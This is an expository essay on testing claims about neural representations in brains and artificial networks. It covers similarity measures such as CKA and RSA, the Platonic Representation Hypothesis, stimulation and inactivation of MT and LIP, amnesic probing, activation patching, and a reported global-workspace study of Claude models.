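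A good similarity measure should respond only to changes that affect what a network can do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), by Frances Ding and colleagues, tests this by comparing similarity scores with differences in accuracy, an independent measure of function. Each of the popular measures had weaknesses, and in some settings all of them failed. CKA could fail to detect the loss of many low-variance components that mattered for accuracy, as the example with two features would suggest. An older method, which rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, did surprisingly well.

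In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Nathan Cloos and colleagues adjusted artificial data to raise its similarity score against recordings from real neurons. The data could reach a high score without encoding the variables of the animal's task in the way the neurons did, especially when the score was CKA. What counted as a good score depended on both the measure and the recordings.

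These results come from deliberate attempts to produce misleading scores, and ordinary training may rarely produce such cases. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that linear CKA was among the better measures at separating trained vision networks from untrained ones and agreed well with comparisons of the networks' behaviour. Linear regression, which neuroscientists often prefer, agreed less well. CKA can therefore be useful for comparing ordinary networks, even though a high value doesn't guarantee that two systems work alike.

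### Vision networks and the visual cortex

Many researchers have used these scores to argue that networks trained to recognise objects resemble the primate visual system. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict behaviour and recordings from visual areas. In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that we can learn little from such rankings about whether a network sees as people do. The benchmarks mostly use images in which many features vary together, so a network can predict the data from the wrong features. Psychologists instead run experiments that change one feature at a time. Bowers and colleagues reviewed a range of these experiments and concluded that the networks failed to reproduce most of the results. For example, many networks identify objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape.

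Other researchers published replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues agreed that current models were incomplete, but said researchers should turn the psychological experiments into further benchmarks and test every model on them. They also argued that a theory of vision has to make predictions for any image, which the networks do and most verbal theories do not. Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't refute the approach.

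Both replies are reasonable defences of using networks as models, but neither justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, which was the inference the critics mainly objected to. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, made the same objection to Brain-Score's predictions of IT activity. The choice of images also matters in real data. In 2021 Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam reported that, depending on the images, the match between networks and human visual cortex ranged from almost nothing to nearly the best that noise in the scans would allow.

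### Comparing many models on chosen stimuli

Defenders of these methods can ask which of several models scores best, without claiming that a high score is convincing on its own. They don't need to know what counts as a good score, as long as the models predict different ones. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a brain area responds to category or to shape. With the round animals and long tools, both models predict the same distance table, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. With one stimulus for each combination of category and shape, an area that responds only to category would correlate at 1 with the category model and at −0.5 with the shape model.

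Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), who criticize some uses of representational similarity analysis (RSA) in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, say that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They recommend building distance tables from explicit hypotheses, such as that an area responds to image brightness. They consider the inference much weaker when the table comes from another complex system, because the researcher then doesn't know which features produced it.

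A distance table also contains more information than a single linear probe provides. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that a linear probe shows how activity patterns are arranged along one direction. If noise is equally strong in every direction, or the researcher has rescaled the activity to make it so, the full table captures the information available along any direction. This is a good reason to compare whole tables, but later stages may not use that information, and the same is true of information found with a probe.

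Real networks are often hard to tell apart because too many of them do well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* compared nine vision networks, with between 8 and 201 layers, to scans of human IT cortex. It reweighted the features in each network to fit the scans, and all nine fitted well despite being very different. Reweighting is useful because a network could have the right features in the wrong proportions, like the one with the unit multiplied by 10, but it also makes the models harder to tell apart.

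A researcher can use a recovery test to measure how well an analysis identifies the right model when fitting is flexible. The test generates artificial data from one model and checks whether the analysis picks that model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) ran this test on networks that predict people's similarity judgements. With flexible fitting, the analysis chose the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements about sets of three objects. In real studies, the true model is probably not among the candidates, so a network could win only because it is easier to fit to the data.

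Choosing stimuli on which models disagree can help more than collecting more data. In 2020 Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte generated images that two networks classified differently, then asked people to classify them. Networks that agree on ordinary photographs can disagree sharply on such images. Adding a long animal and a round tool follows the same strategy, but generating images this way doesn't require the researcher to know in advance which features distinguish the models.

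Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, changed the distance table itself. They argue that very small distances are mostly noise, and that differences among very large distances may tell us little about function, because once a later stage can easily distinguish two stimuli, moving them further apart doesn't help. They therefore set a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and transform each distance d:

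- If d is at or below l, it becomes 0.
- If d is between l and u, it becomes (d − l)/(u − l).
- If d is at or above u, it becomes 1.

With thresholds of 2 and 6, distances of 1, 4, 9 and 30 become 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. As the thresholds move closer together, the table records little more than which stimuli are neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the transformed tables could match an area of one person's brain to the same area in other people, and a network layer to its counterpart in separately trained copies of the network. The transformed tables did about as well as ordinary RSA.

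This makes the comparison less sensitive to outliers, since a stimulus 30 units away counts no more than one just beyond the upper threshold. It doesn't help with confounded stimuli, though. In the animals and tools example, the distances are already 0 or 1, so with any thresholds from 0 to 1, the two systems still correlate at 1 for the first set of stimuli and −0.5 for the second.

### Do large models converge?

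In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used similarity scores to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Huh and colleagues' main measure counts shared neighbours. For each picture in a set, it finds the 10 other pictures that a vision model places closest to it. It then finds the 10 captions that a language model, given only the captions, places closest to that picture's caption. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that match. More capable language models had higher scores with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement. With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated models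 would share about 1% of their neighbours, so 0.16 is far above chance but still far from a complete match.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trend with size is real and identified two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is through width, the number of units in a layer. If two systems with p units each produce only independent random noise in response to n stimuli, their linear CKA averages about p/(n + p).

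| Units in each system | Average CKA between unrelated noise, with 1,000 stimuli |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 |

A version of CKA that leaves out each stimulus's similarity to itself removes most of this bias. The other problem is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances of a high score.

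Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by comparing each score with the scores expected from unrelated representations. Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are close to one another. Convergence on neighbours is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because items can have the same neighbours at very different distances. For example, items at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as items at 0, 1 and 100.

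Other tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the relationship between performance and similarity is limited to the overlap of neighbours, and that the data used for the comparison must explain part of the similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared the shortest networks of links that connect all the items in each model. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), larger models shared more of these links, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to be nearly the same length. So the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but it concerns which items are linked more than how far apart they are.

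A real trend in shared neighbours could have a cause other than convergence on reality. Captions of two beach photographs share words, and the photographs share colours, so a model of captions and a model of images could place the same items near each other only because those words and colours tend to occur together. A researcher could check this by measuring how much agreement a simple count of shared words produces. The choice of items matters especially for measures based on neighbours. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that versions of CKA that emphasise nearby items were more sensitive to the particular stimuli than linear CKA was.

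If the hypothesis is right and brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found support for this in studies that compared language models with brain scans. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found the opposite for vision. It trained decoders to classify images from monkey recordings and from network activations, then measured whether the two decoders leaned towards the same answers on the same images. Networks agreed with one another about as well as monkeys agreed with one another, but networks agreed less with monkeys, and the more accurately a network classified images, the less it agreed with monkeys. The networks could therefore be converging on a representation that monkeys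 don't share, at least in the activity relevant to classifying these images.

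## Testing the claim by intervention

Researchers can compute a similarity score, train a probe or compare two curves without disturbing the system. To find out whether the system uses a signal, they have to change the signal. If the signal represents a variable, setting it to the value it takes when the variable is X should make the system behave as if the variable were X, even when it is not.

Suppose a car's cruise control reads the speed from a sensor that gives 5 volts at 50 kilometres per hour and 6 volts at 60. If the voltage represents speed, feeding the cruise control 6 volts while the car is travelling at 50 should make it ease off the engine as much as it would at 60. This tests the size of the change as well as its direction. Cutting the sensor's wire is a weaker test. It would probably change the car's behaviour, but so would cutting the battery cable, which doesn't represent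 speed.

Even a change of the right size can mislead if the system uses one variable to estimate another. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, describes people who judge an object's weight by its visual texture. The example is a criticism of studies that link decoding to behaviour, but interventions have the same problem. Changing a texture signal from papery to rocky could raise someone's estimate of the weight, although the signal doesn't represent weight. Brooke-Wilson recommends looking for other ways the brain would use the variable. A signal for weight should also affect how far the person expects a pillow to sink under the object. Some intermediate signals may never reach a person's decisions, and a test that measures only decisions will miss them.

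### Stimulating motion-sensitive cortex

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested whether cells in the middle temporal area (MT) provide the evidence for judgements of motion. More than 90% of MT cells respond selectively to direction. Cells that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a weak current can drive mainly cells with one preferred direction. Monkeys did the moving-dots task, and on half the trials the researchers passed a 10-microamp current through an electrode in one column while the dots moved.

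*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports results for 62 sites in three monkeys. Electrical stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it made the monkey choose the cells' preferred direction more often. If the current had only disturbed the monkeys, pushing their choices either way at random, 29 or more of the 30 effects would favour the preferred direction about once in 35 million times.

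Newsome and colleagues measured the current's effect as the percentage of extra dots that would have to move together to produce the same change in choices. This was 7.7% in one experiment and 20.1% in another. With a shift of 7.7%, a monkey that sees 5% of the dots drift against the preferred direction should answer as if 2.7% were drifting in the preferred direction.

Several results suggest that the current affected the evidence rather than just pushing the monkey's eyes towards a target. The effect disappeared or became much weaker when the dots were outside the part of the scene that the stimulated cells respond to. The researchers also stimulated sites with many preferred directions, so stimulation was not tied to a single eye movement. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. In later experiments where monkeys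 answered when ready, stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite direction, as we would expect if it added to evidence that builds up.

These experiments test the direction of the effect better than its size. Nobody knew how many cells the current activated or how much faster those cells fired, so the researchers could not predict that a given current would have the same effect as 7.7% of the dots.

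Lesions also support the claim. When experimenters destroyed a few square millimetres of MT, monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction of motion in the affected half of the scene. The lesion had no effect in the other half, or on judgements of the tilt of stationary stripes. With practice, the monkeys recovered within a week. A complete lesion of MT on one side left a smaller but permanent deficit, so other pathways contributed to some of the recovery.

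Movshon thinks MT is probably the strongest candidate in the cortex for Teller's bridge locus, the immediate basis of perception. But he cites experiments in which perceived motion directly contradicted what MT activity would predict. MT cells can therefore provide evidence for the judgement in Newsome's task without determining everything a person or a monkey sees.

### Silencing the lateral intraparietal area

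The case that the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) represents accumulated evidence began with its average activity, which climbs as accumulated evidence would. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and MT while monkeys judged motion, then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that suppresses firing. LIP activity resembled the accumulation of evidence and correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, while MT activity correlated with them more weakly. Yet silencing MT severely impaired the judgements, and silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them.

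The drug changed the monkeys' behaviour in another task, where they could freely choose between targets, so it did affect LIP. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision-related activity in LIP might reflect a secondary process. Ranking the two areas by how closely their activity resembled the decision would have put them in the wrong order for this test.

In 2019 Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported that silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in monkeys impaired their decisions about motion. The impairment was greater when the moving dots were in the affected half of the visual field than when the response targets were. This suggested that LIP contributes more to evaluating what the monkey sees than to planning where it will look.

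Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, proposed that other parts of the brain can take over from LIP. They silenced LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. This bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

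The researchers confirmed with recordings that the silenced cells had not recovered, and two monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a scanning study that may show part of the compensation. After LIP inactivation, several areas in both hemispheres became more active when monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against it.

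A researcher can easily miss a temporary effect by averaging over a whole session. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero by trial 500, its average over a 1,000-trial session is only 5 points.

This doesn't fully explain the result of Katz and colleagues, who found no effect at any stage of their sessions and took this as evidence against several forms of compensation. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as the earlier studies, so in those studies the surviving LIP cells may have compensated sooner. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz's display may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time. An experiment using Katz's display with the larger injections could test both suggestions.

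### What a null result can show

If silencing an area has no effect, the animal didn't need the silenced cells to perform as well as it did in that task. Those cells might still contribute in an intact brain. For example, if two areas both represent the accumulated total and a later stage can read it from either one, silencing one area may change nothing.

The more likely an experiment is to miss a real contribution, the less a null result should lower our confidence that the area contributes. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that LIP contributes to the decision, and that an experiment will find no effect 95% of the time if it doesn't. The table shows how a null result changes our estimate.

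| Chance of missing the effect if LIP contributes | Probability that LIP contributes after a null result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 46% |

Compensation raises the chance of missing a real effect, so it makes a null result weaker evidence. But appealing to compensation after every null result makes the claim impossible to test by intervention. Jeurissen and colleagues avoid this problem by also predicting a measurable effect that appears early and fades.

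A positive result can also be hard to interpret. Silencing one area can disturb others that depend on its input. We would expect the bias that Jeurissen and colleagues found if LIP carried evidence, but also if it carried the value of a target or the animal's prior expectation. They found no consistent effect on how sensitive the monkeys were to the strength of the evidence. Stimulation provides more specific support. In an earlier experiment they cite, stimulating LIP cells caused a small bias and changed response times by about as much as a small change in the accumulated total would.

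Inactivation is more informative when a theory predicts a particular kind of error. Stine and colleagues proposed that the superior colliculus detects when the accumulated evidence is large enough to act on. If so, silencing it on one side should make a monkey need more evidence before choosing a target on the other side. They fitted an accumulation model to the choices and response times and found that the required amount had risen by 31.9%.

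### Removing what a probe reads

Researchers can intervene much more precisely on an artificial network than on a brain, because they can read and overwrite every activation. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information that a linear probe uses and then checks whether the network's output changes.

In the earlier probing example, two cells fire at 30 and 20 spikes per second for a face and at 20 and 30 for a house, and the probe subtracts the second rate from the first. To remove the information, we replace both rates with their average, so both cells fire at 25 for either image. A later stage that subtracts the rates can no longer distinguish faces from houses, while one that adds them still gets a total of 50. The removal therefore changes the output only if later stages used the difference that the probe read.

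In a real network, a new probe can often find the same information along another direction after the first is removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the removal until a linear probe did no better than chance. They applied this to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Removing information about parts of speech made BERT's predictions much worse, but removing information about where phrases begin and end made little difference. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not indicate how much BERT relied on that property.

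Removing many directions damages a network even if they have nothing to do with the property, so Elazar and colleagues compared their results with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. This comparison doesn't rule out confounds. If the probe identifies a word's part of speech partly from its length, the procedure will also remove information about length, and that loss may cause the damage. In 2022 Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma showed that such methods can leave some of the target property in place while destroying other features that the task requires.

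### Swapping a value in a network that adds

Removal can show that a network depends on some information, but not which variable the information is about. Activation patching is more specific. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies some of its activations and inserts them while the network processes a different input. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues used such swaps to compare a network with an algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes the same swap in both and checks whether their outputs still agree.

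Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one of its units holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 6 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and 19 for the numbers 4, 6 and 9. We run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the unit's activation with the one it had for 4, 6 and 9. If we are right, the network should add 10 to 3 and output 13.

| What later layers take from the unit | Output after the swap |
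|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The total | 19 |
| Nothing | 6 |

A researcher who predicted only that the output would rise would count an output of 9, 13, 16 or 19 as a success. The exact prediction rules out all but one of the possibilities in the table. In practice, researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the network gives the predicted answer.

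A network may also spread a variable across many units. Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a direction, or a set of directions called a subspace, and swaps only the activity along it. The method can find such variables, but it can also find directions that produce the right output without representing the variable.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

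In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can happen in a network that has three hidden units and outputs the number it receives.

| | Weight in the output | Input 3 | Input 7 | Input 3 after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Unit B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit C | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Output | | 3 | 7 | 7 |

In normal use, unit C carries the number to the output. Unit A also follows the number but does not affect the output. Unit B can affect the output but is always 0. The patch changes activity only along the direction in which A and B rise together. A and B add up to 3 for the first input and 7 for the second, so the patch raises each by 2. The network then outputs 7, as it does for the second input.

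The patch uses the information in A to switch on B, a route that the network otherwise never uses. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the patched direction carries the number. Makelov and colleagues found subspaces of this kind in a real language model as it identified who had received something in a sentence.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad. Even a direction that carries a variable in normal use can often be split into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't. They also argued that the illusions in the language model came from how Makelov's group had trained and tested the subspaces.

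The reply makes it harder to call a direction illusory just because one can split it this way. The objection still applies to the direction in the example, because B never varies with the input. Researchers can check whether the part of the patch that changes the output also varies in ordinary runs, and whether the patched values lie within their usual range.

### When any mapping is allowed

Distributed alignment search uses a linear mapping between activations and variables. In 2025 Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved that if the mapping need not be linear, then under fairly mild conditions some mapping will align any network with any algorithm, so that every interchange intervention gives the predicted answer. The main conditions are that the network's layers keep different inputs distinct and that later layers can produce every possible output.

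The mapping succeeds because it can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a network multiplies its first two inputs and adds the third, so 2, 3 and 4 give 10. Its first layer copies the inputs, but the researcher claims that this layer already holds the product of the first two. An unrestricted mapping can read the 2 and the 3 from the layer and multiply them to get 6. To set the product to 20, it can replace them with 4 and 5. The network then outputs 24, as the claim predicts, although the first layer has not multiplied anything.

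Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights. These models could not do the language task being tested, but the mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Newman's objection therefore also applies to intervention if the researcher is free to define what counts as setting the variable.

A linear mapping cannot multiply two numbers itself, because no weighted sum of two numbers equals their product for every pair. It also resembles the weighted sums that a network's layers compute, but it might miss a variable that the network uses in a nonlinear form.

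A linear mapping can also be too permissive. In the network that adds, suppose an early layer only copies the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If we raise the first two copies until they add up to 10, the output is 13. The layer passes the test for holding the sum of the first two numbers, although the network hasn't added them yet. The result shows that later layers use those two numbers only through their sum.

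Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers can still measure how much of a result comes from the mapping by fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network, and to rival algorithms that reach the same answers by different steps. If these do just as well, the original match is uninformative. Testing the mapping on new inputs helps catch one that has only memorised the right outputs, though a mapping that has learned to multiply would still pass. A mapping is less likely to pass by accident if the researcher fits it on one task and then uses it unchanged to predict the effect of the same swap on several others.

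### A global workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can access. Gurnee and colleagues reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

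They began by looking for activity that could affect what a model says. For each layer ℓ, they calculated:

J = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, h_final is the list at the last layer for the same or a later token, and E is an average over tokens in 1,000 texts. J therefore describes how a small change at layer ℓ typically affects the final activations. Combining J with the weights that turn the final activations into tokens gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is activity that combines a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

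Several of their findings are structural matches with the theory:

- *Location.* The directions carry persistent, abstract content only in a middle band, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.
- *Capacity.* About 25 directions are active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in activity.
- *Broadcast.* The next layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.
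- *Sudden entry.* When the input is a blend of two country names, early layers change smoothly with the proportions of the blend, while layers from the start of the band switch sharply from one country to the other.

These matches are weak evidence for a workspace. The method selects directions that have large effects on the end of the network, so we should expect later layers to amplify them. Capacity depends on what counts as an item. When the model was given a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-space at a time, but when it was given a list of 80 animal names, nearly all of them appeared, including some it had not yet processed. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category rather than storing 80 words. They also acknowledge that the apparent start of the band could be an artifact of their method. They measured the sharp switch between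 countries without using the J-space, so that result is harder to dismiss, but other researchers have found similar boundaries in the middle layers of language models without needing the workspace theory to explain them.

The causal tests provide better evidence. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

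The researchers also applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about its capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. If the directions fully captured the variables, the ordinary strength should have been enough. The failures mostly involved concepts that were weakly present in the J-space before the swap, especially numbers. The model may process those concepts elsewhere or represent them along directions that don't match single tokens.

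Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether activity outside the J-space could have the same effect. They estimated each unspoken concept's pattern of activity without using the J-space, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the J-space from changing, so most of the effect of swapping the outside part had passed through the J-space. The drop also makes it less likely that the swaps work only by switching on an unused route, as in the network with three units.

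Other tests show that information can be present in the J-space without being used, so reading the J-space alone doesn't show which tasks depend on it. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was active in the J-space both when the model named an author who wrote in that language and when it continued the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Replacing character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's reported count from 46 to 65, but did not change where it broke the line.

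When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and classify sentiment. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell, reaching almost zero when they did this across the widest range of layers. They describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the others as flexible. This fits the theory, but they also suggest defining automatic processing as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make automatic tasks bypass the J-space whatever the experiment found. To test the theory, researchers need to classify tasks as automatic or flexible beforehand, and Gurnee and colleagues say that for many tasks they can't yet predict whether the J-space will be involved.

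Removing J-space activity also made the models describe their own experience in more detached, mechanical language. Their descriptions of how another person felt changed in the same way, so the result gives no particular reason to think the models were reporting their own experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the research, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions.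 Their involvement probably improved the tests, but it doesn't replace replication by another group.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with the brain. They haven't shown that Claude contains separate specialised processors that compete to enter the workspace, and information passes through Claude's layers in one direction, whereas the brain uses loops to sustain activity. The swaps support the claim that Claude uses certain directions to represent a spider or a country in several kinds of reasoning. Whether those directions form a global workspace depends on how much of the theory's architecture the term requires.
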